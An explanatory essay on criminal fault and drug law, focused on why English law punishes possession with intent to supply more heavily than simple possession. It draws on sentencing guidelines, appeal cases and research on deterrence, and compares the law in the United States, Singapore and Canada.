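# Intent versus harm in criminal law: why possession with intent to supply is punished differently from simple possession

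## What do harm and intent mean in criminal law?

Criminal law sets out how a state prosecutes and punishes people for wrongs against the public. How severely a court punishes depends mostly on the harm a person caused or threatened and on their state of mind when they acted. More serious harm usually goes with a more blameworthy state of mind. But a person may try to kill and miss, or kill without meaning to, and lawmakers then have to decide how much weight to give the harm and how much to give the state of mind.

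U.S. federal sentences roughly illustrate how intent affects punishment. In fiscal year 2025, the average prison sentence was 2 months for drug possession (107 cases), 87 months for drug trafficking (16,222), 83 months for manslaughter (94) and 286 months for murder (405), according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials in Each Circuit and District* and its companion tables. A person sentenced for possession may have carried the same amount of the same drug as a person sentenced for trafficking, and manslaughter and murder both involve a death. Much of the difference within each pair lies in what the person intended.

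"Trafficking" covers more than selling. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) uses a single guideline, §2D1.1, for manufacture, import, export and trafficking, for possession with intent to do any of these, and for attempt and conspiracy. The 87-month average therefore includes people who may have sold nothing as well as people who sold by the kilo.

The four numbers are a poor measure of how much intent matters on its own, though. Federal cases are not typical of American crime, because the states prosecute most killings and most simple drug possession. The Commission counts every sentence of 470 months or more, including life, as 470, which lowers the murder average. It counts probation as zero months. Only 55 of the 107 people in the possession group went to prison, and the group's median sentence is zero. All but one of the 107 pleaded guilty, and since American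 lawyers often bargain over the charge, the recorded offence may not match what the person did. Traffickers also tend to hold far more of the drug than people convicted of simple possession. The higher average sentence for trafficking than for manslaughter means little, because the median for trafficking is slightly lower, at 70 months against 71.

### The parts of an offence

To convict someone, prosecutors normally have to prove a conduct element (*actus reus*) and a fault element (*mens rea*). The conduct element is what the person did, in what circumstances and, for some offences, with what result. The fault element is the state of mind that the offence requires. For example, a shopper who walks out with a laptop, intending never to pay for it, meets both elements of theft, while one who forgot to pay meets only the conduct element. Prosecutors do not have to prove any fault element for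 a minority of offences, known as strict liability offences.

The Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, uses "culpability" in its 2026 paper *Homicide Offences* to mean how blameworthy someone is for their conduct, which depends on several things, including the fault element. Two people may both intend to kill, but one may be much less to blame because a serious mental illness distorted their judgement.

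Intention also differs from motive. A son who kills his dying father out of pity intends the death as much as a contract killer does. Later regret does not undo an intention, and ignorance of the criminal law is no defence.

### Levels of fault

Suppose a tenant is clearing out his third-floor flat when a microwave falls from the balcony and fractures a pedestrian's skull. The harm is the same in every version below, and only the tenant's state of mind changes.

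In the worst case, a man three floors up sees a neighbour he hates and aims at her. This is intention in the ordinary sense. Under the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Crown Court Compendium Part I* (2024), which English judges use to help them direct juries, a person intends a result if they act in order to bring it about. That definition does not depend on the odds of success, so the difficulty of hitting anyone from that height does not help him.

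Now suppose he only wants to be rid of the microwave and does not aim to hurt anybody, but he can see a dense queue at the bus stop directly below. A jury may still find that he intended serious injury, though it does not have to, if it is sure that such injury was virtually certain, barring something unexpected, and that he realised this. The test comes from *Woollin*, a 1998 House of Lords case. The Compendium gives the example of a man who pours paraffin through a letterbox, lights it and says he wanted only to frighten the person inside. Judges should not replace "virtually certain" with "very high probability".

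On a quieter street, he knows that people walk past now and then, and he lets go anyway. This is recklessness, because he is aware of a risk and it is unreasonable to take it in the circumstances known to him. Throwing furniture out of a burning flat to clear a path for children might well be a reasonable risk, and so not reckless. A person who notices a danger and then shuts it out of their mind in a rage still counts as aware of it.

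In a milder version, he honestly believes that the pavement is fenced off and never looks over the edge. This is negligence, because a reasonable person would have looked. Negligence is less a state of mind than the lack of one. Under the Compendium's rule on mistakes, an honest mistake of fact, even an unreasonable one, defeats a charge that depends on intention or recklessness, but it excuses a crime of negligence only if it was reasonable.

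Finally, if a railing that had passed every inspection gives way while he is carrying the microwave indoors, that is an accident and he is not at fault.

English law has different offences for these gradations. If the tenant intended really serious injury, he is guilty of causing grievous bodily harm with intent, which carries a maximum sentence of life. If he only foresaw some injury, however slight, and went ahead, he is guilty of the lesser offence in section 20 of the Offences Against the Person Act 1861, which carries a maximum of five years. There is no general offence of injuring someone by carelessness, though there are specific ones, notably for drivers.

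American lawyers more often use four levels from the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for legislatures. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the aim was to get rid of words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) finds that half the states now have fault provisions influenced by the Code. The table compares the definitions in UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code* extracts with the English ones.

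| What the tenant has in mind | Model Penal Code | English law |
|---|---|---|
| He aims to hit someone | Purposely | Intention |
| He does not aim to, but knows it is practically certain | Knowingly | The jury may find intention |
| He is aware that it might happen and has no good reason to risk it | Recklessly, if the risk is substantial and taking it is a gross departure from law-abiding conduct | Recklessness, if taking the risk is unreasonable |
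| He is unaware of the risk but should have noticed | Negligently, if the failure is a gross departure from reasonable care | Negligence, to a degree that varies by offence |
| He could not have foreseen it | No fault | No fault |

The biggest difference, in the second row, is that the Code treats near-certainty as a separate level of fault, while English juries have to decide whether it amounts to intention. English recklessness is also slightly easier to prove, since the risk need not be substantial. If a statute names no level of fault, the Code requires at least recklessness.

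Knowledge has a separate role in English law, applying to facts rather than results, and it matters a good deal for possession. In the Compendium's example of a person who receives stolen goods, to *know* that they are stolen is to be sure of it, and to *believe* it is to realise that there is no other reasonable explanation. Merely suspecting that they might be stolen is not enough for that offence. A jury can treat a deliberate failure to ask questions as evidence of knowledge. The Code more directly counts awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge, unless the person actually believes the opposite.

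### Crimes with a result and crimes without one

Murder is a result crime, an offence that is complete only when a specified harm occurs. In England, a person commits murder by unlawfully killing someone with the intention to kill or cause really serious injury.

An inchoate offence consists of moving towards another crime without completing it. The most common are attempt, conspiracy (agreeing with others to commit a crime), and encouraging or assisting a crime. Attempted murder requires an intention to kill and an act that is more than merely preparatory to the killing, and the Law Commission proposes to keep both requirements. An intention to cause serious injury is enough for murder but not for attempted murder, so attempted murder requires a worse state of mind. Because nobody has died, the prosecution's case depends much more on what the accused intended.

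Possession offences apply at an even earlier stage, because a person can commit one without taking any step towards another crime. Holding a thing hardly looks like an act, so the Model Penal Code defines possession as an act if the person knowingly obtained the thing, or was aware of controlling it for long enough to have been able to get rid of it. Simple possession of a drug requires only knowingly having it.

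Possession with intent to supply adds a further intent, which is an intention to do something beyond the act itself. The offence is complete once someone possesses the drugs with that intention, even if they never supply them. Burglary can work the same way, because someone who breaks into a house meaning to steal is already a burglar, even if there is nothing worth taking. A fault element can also concern something beyond the conduct without requiring intention. In the Compendium's direction on arson by a person who is reckless about endangering life, the prosecution has to prove the fire and the defendant's awareness of the risk, but not that anyone was in danger.

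### How judges measure seriousness

After conviction, harm and intent become questions of degree. Under section 63 of the Sentencing Code, which applies to every offence in England and Wales, a court assessing how serious an offence is must consider the offender's culpability and any harm that the offence "caused", "was intended to cause" or "might foreseeably have caused".

Harm in this sense is much broader than the damage done. If the tenant aims the microwave at his neighbour and it lands a metre to her left, the only harm caused is a cracked paving slab, but the judge must also consider the injury he intended. Intention therefore counts twice, once in assessing culpability and once in assessing harm. The section does not specify how much weight an intended injury carries compared with an actual one, and people have long disagreed about whether luck of this kind should change a sentence.

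Harm does not need an identifiable victim either. Guidance from the Sentencing Council, which writes sentencing guidelines for England and Wales, lists the community, the general public, the state and the environment among the possible victims. A drug offence can therefore count as harmful even when no particular user has suffered.

The Sentencing Council's *Seriousness Annex A*, an early draft, ranked culpability from deliberate through reckless and negligent to low or none. According to the draft, this scale is less useful for an offence that already requires intention, since everyone convicted of it is near the top. For such an offence, the judge considers other factors, such as how much planning went into the crime and whether the person led it or played a minor part.

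Sentencing involves three figures that are easy to confuse. The maximum sentence is the most that Parliament allows for an offence. The starting point is the guideline figure from which a judge begins after categorising the case by culpability and harm. The actual sentence is what the judge imposes after adjusting for factors such as previous convictions, remorse and a guilty plea. Maximums can be a bad guide to the sentences judges impose, because they have to allow for the worst imaginable case. In England, life imprisonment is the maximum sentence for manslaughter but is compulsory for murder. The Law Commission's *Law of homicide* (2026) explains that murder is the only offence with a mandatory life sentence, and that the judge sets the minimum term the offender must serve before being considered for release.

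In American federal courts, the base offence level is roughly equivalent to the starting point. The U.S. Sentencing Commission sets it at 38 for second-degree murder and 29 for voluntary manslaughter. For a person with no criminal record, those levels correspond to about 235 to 293 months and 87 to 108 months in prison before any adjustments. The four averages at the beginning are of actual sentences, after all adjustments.

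### Intent set against harm

The grid below sorts the main offences in English law by state of mind and by whether anyone has died. The rows are not a strict ranking of blame.

| State of mind | Someone dies | No harm need occur |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to kill | Murder | Attempted murder |
| Intention to cause really serious injury, but not to kill | Murder | Attempting to cause grievous bodily harm |
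| Recklessness or gross negligence | Manslaughter | No offence, unless a specific one applies |
| Intention to pass on a drug | Sometimes manslaughter, if the holder supplies the drug and it kills | Possession with intent to supply |
| Knowledge of holding a drug, with no plan to pass it on | No homicide offence if the holder takes it and dies | Simple possession |
| No fault | Pure accident, no crime | No crime |

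Manslaughter also covers some people who intended to kill but have a partial defence, such as loss of control, and some who caused a death by committing a less serious but dangerous crime.

The "sometimes" in the drug row depends on causation. In *Rebelo*, a 2021 appeal that the Compendium summarises, a man had sold a toxic chemical as a food supplement to a woman who became addicted to it and died. The trial judge told the jury that if her decision to risk death was, or might have been, fully free, voluntary and informed, then the seller had only set the scene and had not caused her death. The jury convicted him of manslaughter, and the Court of Appeal upheld the verdict. Other prosecutions have had difficulty with causation, and the Law Commission has asked for views on whether England needs a separate offence of supplying unlawful drugs that result in a death.

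## Why is possession with intent to supply punished more than simple possession?

When police in England catch someone with cocaine, the offence depends on what that person meant to do with it. The usual punishment is a fine if they meant to take it themselves, but they will probably go to prison if they meant to pass it on, even to a friend for free. The main reason is that a supplier endangers other people and often makes money from their dependence. This reason applies much more to a wholesaler than to an addict who sells to pay for the next dose or a man who buys for a party, but the offence covers all of them.

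### The offences and their maximum sentences

The main English drug offences are in the *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971*. Section 4 makes it an offence to supply a controlled drug to another person, to offer to supply one, or to be concerned in either. Section 5(2) covers unlawfully having a controlled drug, which is simple possession. Section 5(3) covers having one, "whether lawfully or not", with intent to supply it to someone else in breach of section 4. A pharmacist who intends to sell the shop's morphine on the street therefore commits the section 5(3) offence, even though the shop holds the morphine legally.

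A good purpose can also excuse possession. A mother who takes heroin from her son's room to stop him using it has a defence if she destroys it, or hands it to someone entitled to have it, as soon as she reasonably can.

Before 1971, the same maximum penalty applied to users and traffickers. James Callaghan, the Home Secretary who introduced the first version of the Misuse of Drugs Bill, explained why in Hansard (1970). Traffickers "could rarely be caught in the act of supply", so courts had to sentence them for possession, and the maximum for possession had to be high enough for a trafficker. Judges usually sentenced well below it. Callaghan took the new offence of possession with intent to supply from American and Canadian law. After a change of government, his successor, Reginald Maudling, introduced an almost identical Bill. Maudling said in Hansard's *Misuse of Drugs Bill* that its first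 purpose was to "distinguish sharply" between possession and trafficking.

Separating the two offences let Parliament lower the maximum sentence for possessing heroin from 10 years to 7, and for possessing cannabis from 10 years to 5, while raising the maximum for trafficking in either drug from 10 years to 14.

The table compares the maximum prison terms in the *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971* as first passed with those in *Drug offences*, the Sentencing Council's guide for the public. Class A contains the drugs the law treats as most harmful.

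| Class | Examples | Possession, 1971 and now | Intent to supply, 1971 | Intent to supply, now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Heroin, cocaine, LSD | 7 years | 14 years | Life |
| B | Cannabis, codeine | 5 years | 14 years | 14 years |
| C | Anabolic steroids, khat | 2 years | 5 years | 14 years |

The maximum penalties for possession are the same as they were in 1971, so the gap has widened only because Parliament has raised the penalties for supply. The Controlled Drugs (Penalties) Act 1985 raised the maximum for supplying Class A drugs from 14 years to life, and the Criminal Justice Act 2003 raised the maximum for Class C drugs from 5 years to 14.

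The Class C increase coincided with a relaxation of the law on cannabis. The government moved cannabis from Class B to Class C in early 2004, as the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Policing cannabis as a Class C drug* describes, while increasing the sentence for supply. Without the increase, the maximum for supplying cannabis would have dropped from 14 years to 5. Instead it stayed where it was, while the maximum for possessing cannabis fell from 5 years to 2. (Cannabis went back to Class B in 2009.)

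### Five grams of cocaine

In practice the gap is wider than the maximums suggest. Suppose police stop several people, each carrying 5 g of cocaine. Judges sentence those who meant to take all of it under the Sentencing Council's guideline *Possession of a controlled drug*, and those who meant to pass some on under its guideline *Supplying or offering to supply a controlled drug*, which also covers possession with intent.

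| What the holder planned | Role | Starting point | Usual range |
|---|---|---|---|
| To take it all | Not relevant | Fine of 150% of weekly income | Smaller fine to 51 weeks in prison |
| To supply it, but not by selling directly to users | Lesser | 18 months | Community order to 3 years |
| The same | Significant | 3 years 6 months | 2 to 5 years |
| To sell it directly to users | Lesser | 3 years | 2 years to 4 years 6 months |
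| The same | Significant | 4 years 6 months | 3 years 6 months to 7 years |

For someone who earns £500 a week, the first row means a fine of £750. The actual sentence is often lower than the starting point.

For simple possession, the class of drug alone decides the starting point, though a large quantity can push the sentence up. For supply, the judge looks at harm and role. Harm has four categories, based mainly on weight. The typical amount of cocaine is 5 g for category 4, the lowest, and 5 kg for category 1, the highest. But selling directly to users puts the offence in category 3 or above, however little the seller has. The judge then adjusts for quantity within the category, so a person who planned to sell only 5 g could expect a sentence below the starting point in the last row.

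Under the guideline, culpability depends on the offender's role. Someone has a significant role if, for example, they manage part of the operation or expect to make a lot of money. Someone who follows orders, or who has been pressured or exploited, usually has a lesser role.

The sentencing ranges overlap at the edges. A person with a large personal stock and a bad record could get several months in prison, while a first offender who meant to pass on a few grams could get a community order. But repeat suppliers, unlike users, face a minimum sentence. For a third Class A trafficking offence, which can be possession with intent, a court must impose at least seven years unless there are exceptional circumstances. A guilty plea can reduce this minimum by up to a fifth.

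### When nobody has bought anything

The last two rows depend on "selling directly to users", which courts take to include even people who have not yet sold anything. In the Court of Appeal case *R v Elis Kola* (2024), police found Kola in a rented car in Cambridge, about 150 miles from his home in York. He had 13.24 g of cocaine in wraps of different weights inside a sock, £180 in cash and a phone that kept ringing but contained no messages about drugs. Kola said the cocaine was for himself, but the jury convicted him of possession with intent.

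The appeal judges said that this was "on any view street dealing" and put it in category 3, although the prosecution had not proved a single sale. But they disagreed with the trial judge about Kola's role. The trial judge had called it significant, partly on the theory that Kola was deleting messages when the police opened the car door. The appeal judges found no good evidence for that and thought he looked like a courier, which lowered the starting point from 4 years 6 months to 3 years. After allowing for his clean record, his immediate admission that there were drugs in the car and the hardship of prison for an Albanian who spoke little English, they cut his sentence from 3 years to 18 months.

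Supplying a drug, offering to supply it and possessing it with intent to supply all have the same maximum sentence and sentencing guideline. A person can commit the offence of offering to supply without having any drugs. In the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Dyer and others* (2013), Sir Brian Leveson noted that the starting points under an earlier guideline were the same for all three offences.

That case came from a police operation in Soho, in which undercover officers bought crack and heroin from 32 dealers. The officers were not going to take the drugs, so these sales could not have harmed a user. The Sentencing Council had still decided that selling to an undercover officer should not reduce a sentence. Leveson explained that a street dealer does not choose to sell to an undercover officer in order to do less harm, and that who turns up to buy is a matter of chance.

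One practical argument for treating planned supply like completed supply is that a much lighter sentence before the first sale would give police a reason to let the sale happen. A dealer arrested between sales is also no less dangerous than one arrested during a sale. The case for equal treatment is weaker for someone who has never supplied anyone and might have changed their mind. The guideline doesn't specifically allow for that possibility, but a judge can give a lower sentence for a clean record or an isolated incident.

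### Why sharing with friends counts

Section 5(3) does not refer to money. According to the Sentencing Council's public guide, supply includes sharing drugs "even if just with friends". The Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most prosecutions in England and Wales, explains in *Drug Offences* that supplying a drug means handing it over so that the other person can use it for their own purposes. Someone who looks after a dealer's stock and means to give it back therefore intends to supply it. Injecting a friend with the friend's own heroin is not supply, although it may be a different offence.

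A drug poses the same health risk to the recipient whether or not they paid for it, which is the best reason for leaving payment out of the definition of supply. A payment requirement would also be easy to get around, because people pay in kind, on credit or with favours.

Taken literally, though, the definition makes many ordinary users suppliers. Prosecutors have some room to avoid charging them that way. If two people agree to buy drugs for themselves and one collects them, it is undesirable under CPS guidance to charge that person with supply. This is technically a supply, but a court would sentence it as simple possession. For young people who pool their money to buy cannabis, a possession charge or a caution may be enough.

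Police stopped Christopher Broomes with 13 wraps of cocaine weighing 9.76 g (*R v Christopher Broomes*, 2024). He said he had bought them for £600 with money pooled among friends, to take together, and he pleaded guilty to possession with intent to supply on that basis. The trial judge put him in category 3, reasoning that it covered every supply made directly to users. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that category 4 applied because Broomes was going to supply his friends but not sell to them, and it reduced his sentence from 25 months to 14.

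Kola and Broomes had fairly similar amounts of the same drug, both in wraps, and both had "lesser" roles. The difference in their plans doubled the starting point, from 18 months to 3 years. Broomes still received 14 months for something close to what the CPS describes as technically a supply. He had previous convictions, including one for a firearms offence, and police had found more than £7,000 in his room. A jury acquitted him of a charge relating to the cash, but the money may help to explain why prosecutors did not treat the case as simple possession.

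Profit matters more at sentencing, and the Sentencing Council has changed its approach to people who sell to feed their own habit. In the Soho case, Leveson held that such dealers were "motivated by financial or other advantage", which at the time indicated a significant role. One dealer, Nadia Pecco, received five rocks of crack a day for selling and said that people had threatened her family. Another, Pamela Bailey, handed 0.114 g of heroin to an officer who had paid Pecco. Bailey had two earlier sets of convictions for supply, and the court set her sentence at 40 months after a discount for pleading guilty.

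Since April 2021, judges have treated an offender's expectation of gaining only enough to support their own drug habit as a sign of a lesser role. For a street dealer in this position, the starting point for the sentence has dropped from 4 years 6 months to 3 years. Because the sentence depends so much on how a judge sees the offender's role, judges may sentence similar offenders differently. The Sentencing Council warns judges that courts have given immediate prison sentences for this offence to a higher proportion of Black, Asian and other ethnic minority offenders than of White offenders, though it adds that there may be many reasons for this.

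### American federal law and Oregon

American federal law draws a similar line. Under section 844 of Title 21 of the U.S. Code, simple possession carries up to a year in prison for a first offence. Section 841 sets the same penalties for distributing a drug and for possessing it with intent to distribute. The maximum for 5 g of cocaine is 20 years. Quantity restricts sentencing more rigidly than in England, because judges must normally impose at least 5 years for 500 g or more of powder cocaine and at least 10 years for 5 kg or more.

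Federal law also counts sharing as distribution, with some exceptions. Giving away a small amount of marijuana is punishable only as simple possession. In *United States v. Swiderski* (1977), a federal appeals court in New York held that two people who buy a drug together to share it immediately are only possessing it.

Oregon went further and stopped treating simple possession of small amounts as a crime after voters approved Measure 110 in 2020. From February 2021, a person with less than 2 g of cocaine, for example, faced only a $100 fine, which they could avoid by calling a helpline for a health screening. Possessing 5 g was still a crime, as was supplying any amount. In 2024, after a steep rise in overdose deaths and complaints about public drug use, the legislature made possession a crime again. It now carries up to 180 days in jail, although counties can send people to treatment instead.

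The same 2024 law made planned and completed supply the same offence again in Oregon, reversing the decision in *State v. Hubbell* (2021). Oregon had no separate offence of possession with intent, and since 1988 its courts had counted holding drugs for sale as delivering them. In *Hubbell*, the Oregon Court of Appeals decided that this was only an attempt to deliver, which carries a lower penalty.

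When the English Act was going through Parliament, it was already unclear whether punishing possession reduces drug use. One speaker in the House of Lords said there was no clear evidence either way on whether restrictions on possession deterred misuse (Hansard, 1971). Studies of drug decriminalization in Oregon under Measure 110 have not settled the question. *Does drug decriminalization increase unintentional drug overdose deaths?* (Spencer, 2023) compared Oregon with a weighted mix of other states and estimated that the measure caused 182 extra deaths in 2021. But fentanyl, a very strong opioid, was spreading through Oregon's drug supply at about the same time. *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon* (Zoorob et al., 2024) adjusted for this and found no link between the measure and deaths.

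### How good are the reasons for the gap?

A user mostly risks their own health, while a supplier puts other people's health at risk. Maudling told the Commons that the basic problem was "how far the community is entitled to interfere with the individual". A student had once asked him why whisky was legal and cannabis was not, and he admitted that young people did not find the official answer convincing. Such doubts are a much stronger reason for leniency towards users than towards suppliers.

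The obvious objection to punishing supply more severely is that buyers consent. If adults may take risks with their own bodies, it is hard to see why helping them do so deserves years in prison. Consent is an important difference between selling someone heroin and shooting them, though Keith Raffan, the MP who proposed the life maximum in 1985, said there was "absolutely no difference" between murder by shotgun during a robbery and murder by heroin for financial gain (Hansard, 1985).

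How far a buyer's consent excuses the supplier depends on the drug and the buyer. A person with a heroin addiction has less choice than someone who tries ecstasy once. Buyers also often do not know what they are getting. According to the CPS, dealers mix fentanyl with heroin or cocaine, and as little as 0.002 g of it can kill. Dealing also affects people other than the buyer. The Soho operation began partly because open dealing had become a public nuisance. Consent therefore seems a strong objection to jailing someone who shares a known drug with informed adult friends, but a weak one to jailing someone who sells heroin to addicts.

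One reason is that a supplier can reach hundreds of users, whereas a user's own stash mostly affects one person. This explains why sentences rise with quantity, but not why intent to supply makes such a difference when the amount is small. For someone with a significant role in supplying cocaine, the starting point rises from 3 years 6 months at 5 g to 10 years at 5 kg, so a thousand times the amount brings less than three times the sentence. The larger jump is from a fine for possessing 5 g to prison for possessing the same amount with intent to supply, even though the supplier may intend to supply only a handful of people.

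Dealers profit from other people's dependence, which is a good reason to blame them more than users or friends who share. A report on the Soho defendants, which the trial judge had in mind when sentencing them, described supply as an occupation that "profits out of the despair of others". But many sellers are dependent themselves. Raffan insisted that the life maximum was aimed at the "godfathers" of the trade, not at addicts who sold to finance their habit. The law made no such distinction and left judges to tell them apart. The 2021 change to the guideline responds to this objection, but an addict who sells on the street still faces a starting point of 3 years.

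Callaghan's point that police rarely catch a sale in progress is a strong argument for having the offence. Without it, a courier with a kilo of heroin might be guilty only of possession. The offence also lets police stop a supply before anyone has taken the drug. The drawback is that a conviction depends on what a jury infers about someone's plans, usually from evidence such as wraps, scales and cash.

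### Do longer sentences for suppliers reduce drug use or deaths?

Politicians have also defended heavy sentences as a deterrent. The main objection is that other people replace the suppliers who go to prison, because the customers still want drugs. Jailing a burglar, by contrast, stops his burglaries for a while.

The history of the 1985 increase is not encouraging. Raffan conceded that few traffickers had received even the existing maximum of 14 years, so raising it to life could have changed only a few sentences directly. The share of drug offenders receiving more than five years had already doubled since 1978, from 3% to 6%. Over roughly the same period, the number of heroin addicts known to the authorities had risen several times over. Courts may have been responding to the epidemic, so the rise does not show that longer sentences failed, only that they were not enough to stop it.

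The most direct attempt to estimate the effect on the market is Kuziemko and Levitt's *An Empirical Analysis of Imprisoning Drug Offenders* (2004), which compared US states that had increased drug punishments by different amounts. It estimated that tougher punishment since 1985 had made cocaine 5% to 15% more expensive than it would otherwise have been. Higher prices probably reduce use somewhat, but this price increase was small given that the number of drug prisoners rose about fifteenfold between 1980 and 2000.

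*More Imprisonment Does Not Reduce State Drug Problems* (2018), from the Pew Charitable Trusts, compared the 50 American states using data for 2014. States that imprisoned more people for drug offences did not have significantly lower rates of drug use or overdose deaths, even after Pew controlled for factors such as income and unemployment. This evidence is limited because states with worse drug problems may imprison more people as a result, which could hide a real benefit, and because the prisoners included some people convicted only of possession.

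Newer work mostly looks at something slightly different from ordinary supply sentences. *Why Locking Up Cartel Members Does not Work* (2025) models how people join and leave drug cartels. The researchers estimate that doubling prison sentences would cut "cartel potential", their measure of future cartel activity, by less than 5%. The model holds recruitment constant, so it mainly captures the effect of keeping members locked up for longer. The true effect would be larger if long sentences put people off joining, but the researchers argue that prison does little to prevent recruitment. Imprisonment without rehabilitation averted only 9% of the cartel potential of the people imprisoned, and the researchers think rehabilitation could triple that share.

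Removing suppliers may even raise the risk of overdose temporarily, because their customers turn to unfamiliar sellers and drugs. Ray and colleagues (2023), in *Spatiotemporal Analysis Exploring the Effect of Law Enforcement Drug Market Disruptions on Overdose*, mapped police drug seizures and overdoses in Indianapolis. In the week after police seized opioids, there were about twice as many fatal overdoses within 500 metres as expected by chance. The study did not examine sentence length, and police may seize drugs where overdoses are already increasing.

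American penalties are harshest when a supplied drug kills someone, in which case federal law sets a minimum sentence of 20 years. *Regression Not-to-the-Mean* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about whether prosecutions in these cases prevent overdose deaths. Lawmakers hoped to deter high-level dealers, but prosecutors usually charge low-level dealers or the friends and relatives of the person who died. Fear of a homicide charge may also discourage people from calling for help during an overdose.

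None of these studies shows whether a four-year sentence for intending to supply 5 g of cocaine prevents more drug use or deaths than a two-year sentence would. The evidence on drug prices suggests that punishing suppliers has some effect, but that each extra year in prison probably adds little. The case for the longest sentences must therefore rest more on what suppliers deserve than on deterrence, and for addicts who sell and friends who share, that is the weakest part of the argument.

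## How do courts prove an intent to supply when nothing has been sold?

When police find drugs but no buyer, English prosecutors have to prove an intent to supply from the circumstances, such as how much the person had, how they had packed it and what was on their phone. The jury must be sure that the person meant to pass some of the drugs on. If the drugs might realistically have been for personal use, the accused is guilty only of simple possession. Some legislatures have made intent easier to prove by telling courts to presume it from the amount alone. Such presumptions risk convicting users as dealers, and courts disagree about whether that risk is acceptable in a fair system.

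### What wraps, scales and phones can prove

The best evidence is usually a message arranging a sale, because it records the plan. Without one, prosecutors rely on things that dealers tend to have and users tend not to. The defence barrister Quentin Hunt, in *Possession With Intent to Supply Drugs*, lists multiple wraps, scales, small bags, large amounts of cash, burner phones, customer contacts and "tick lists" (records of who owes the dealer money).

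Most of this evidence has a possible innocent explanation. Someone with ten wraps may have bought them all for personal use, and someone who buys in bulk may own scales to check that the dealer has not cheated them. Courts therefore consider how well personal use explains all the evidence together. The jury that convicted Elis Kola had no messages about drugs, only circumstances such as his wraps, his ringing phone and his distance from home.

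Quantity matters because people can take only so much. Suppose a man with 30 g of cocaine says he takes a gram a day. He has a month's supply, which would have cost about £1,800 at the price Christopher Broomes said he paid. His story is hard to believe if he earns £1,500 a month and has no savings, but much more plausible if he is well paid and his dealer gives discounts. Expert witnesses help juries judge such claims by giving evidence about prices, purity, normal consumption and the amounts in which dealers sell.

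According to Hunt, quantity alone can sometimes prove intent, but some heavy users keep large stocks for themselves. Defence lawyers can call their own experts, and can challenge an expert who relies mainly on anecdotes. The Court of Appeal has criticised attempts to treat a BMW or a mobile phone as a sign of dealing, since many people who don't deal drugs have them. In another case it overturned the conviction of a woman who lived with a dealer, because knowing about his business did not show that she controlled the drugs.

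### Thirty-five plants in a loft

Even strong evidence of a plan to sell may not be enough, as the Court of Appeal's *Wright, R. v* (2011) shows. In June 2009, police searched Craig Wright's house and found 35 cannabis plants in the loft, with fans, extractors and lined walls. Elsewhere in the house, they found four clear bags of green vegetable matter, digital scales, a grinder and more small bags.

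Wright pleaded guilty to producing cannabis but said it was all for his own use. He was a heavy user who spent about £40 a day on the drug, and he wanted to save money. Prosecutors also charged him with possession with intent to supply, arguing that 35 plants would produce far more than he could smoke. Experts for both sides agreed that the plants were three to four weeks old and two to three months from harvest, but disagreed about how many would survive and how to estimate the yield. The jury convicted Wright, and the judge sentenced him to three years.

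The appeal depended on the age of the plants, which had not yet grown the flowering heads that buyers want. The Court of Appeal accepted that the seedlings were legally cannabis and that Wright possessed them, but held that section 5(3) requires an intention to supply the thing the person has. At most, Wright meant to supply a crop that did not yet exist. His barrister pointed out that the case would be different for a nurseryman who grows seedlings to sell as seedlings.

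The court quashed the conviction but left in place a two-year sentence for production. It did not decide that Wright was telling the truth. Whether he meant to sell the crop still affected the seriousness of the production offence, but the sentencing judge could decide that after hearing evidence without a jury. Prosecutors therefore lost little, but the ruling shows that an intent to supply must concern the drug in the person's possession, and that a general plan to become a dealer is not enough.

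### Singapore's two-gram rule

In Singapore, prosecutors often do not need separate evidence of intent to supply. Under section 17 of its Misuse of Drugs Act, a court must presume that anyone who had more than 2 g of diamorphine (the active drug in heroin) had it for trafficking, unless the accused proves otherwise on the balance of probabilities.

Ho (2025), in *Revisiting the Constitutionality of Presumptions in the Misuse of Drugs Act 1973*, uses an example to explain what is wrong with section 17. Suppose the evidence leaves a 30% chance that the drugs were for personal use. That is easily enough for a reasonable doubt, so a court applying the ordinary rule would acquit the accused of trafficking. Under section 17, the court must convict because the chance of personal use is below 50%.

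A milder presumption would avoid most of the problem by placing only an *evidential* burden on the accused, who would have to point to enough evidence to make personal use a live issue. Prosecutors would then have to prove intent in the normal way. Singapore's presumption places a *persuasive* burden on the accused, who must disprove the intent.

In *Ong Ah Chuan* (1980), the Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Singapore, upheld an earlier version of the rule. It reasoned that possessing the drug was already unlawful, that the accused knew his own purpose best, and that 2 g was many times an addict's typical daily dose. Ho replies that the accused may know his purpose and still find it hard to prove. A user may have no witnesses, and courts tend to dismiss his own word as self-serving. The comparison with a daily dose is also weak, because addicts may buy more than a day's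 supply at a time. The Privy Council said nobody disputed its point about doses, although the defence had argued that 2 g was a normal supply for an addict.

The strongest argument for the rule is that intent is hard to prove and Singapore is close to a major drug-producing region. Singapore's Court of Appeal relied partly on this argument in 2025, when it rejected a challenge by four prisoners sentenced to death. The court held that the constitution requires only some material that is "logically probative" of guilt, and that it was for Parliament to decide how to fight trafficking. It also thought the presumptions would be less effective if they placed only an evidential burden on the accused. Singapore Courts' *Constitutionality of Presumptions under the Misuse of Drugs Act* summarises the judgment.

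That is probably true, but it is unclear how much less effective they would be. In *Ong Ah Chuan*, the prosecution had enough evidence to prove the case without the presumption. Ong's claim that he needed that much heroin for himself was so implausible that he would have lost under the milder rule too. The heavier burden makes a difference only when the judge has a real doubt.

### *Oakes* and the eight vials

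In 1981, Canadian police found David Oakes with eight one-gram vials of hashish oil and $619.45. He said he had bought ten vials for $150 for his own use, and that the money came from a workers' compensation cheque. Under section 8 of the Narcotic Control Act, once the court found that he possessed any amount of a narcotic, he had to prove that he did not mean to traffic in it. If he failed, he faced a maximum of life in prison instead of the seven years for simple possession.

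In *R. v. Oakes* (1986), the Supreme Court of Canada held that presuming an intent to traffic from possession violated the right to be presumed innocent, which Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms expressly protects and Singapore's constitution does not. The government argued that possession is logically connected to trafficking. The court answered that one fact may tend to prove another without proving it beyond reasonable doubt.

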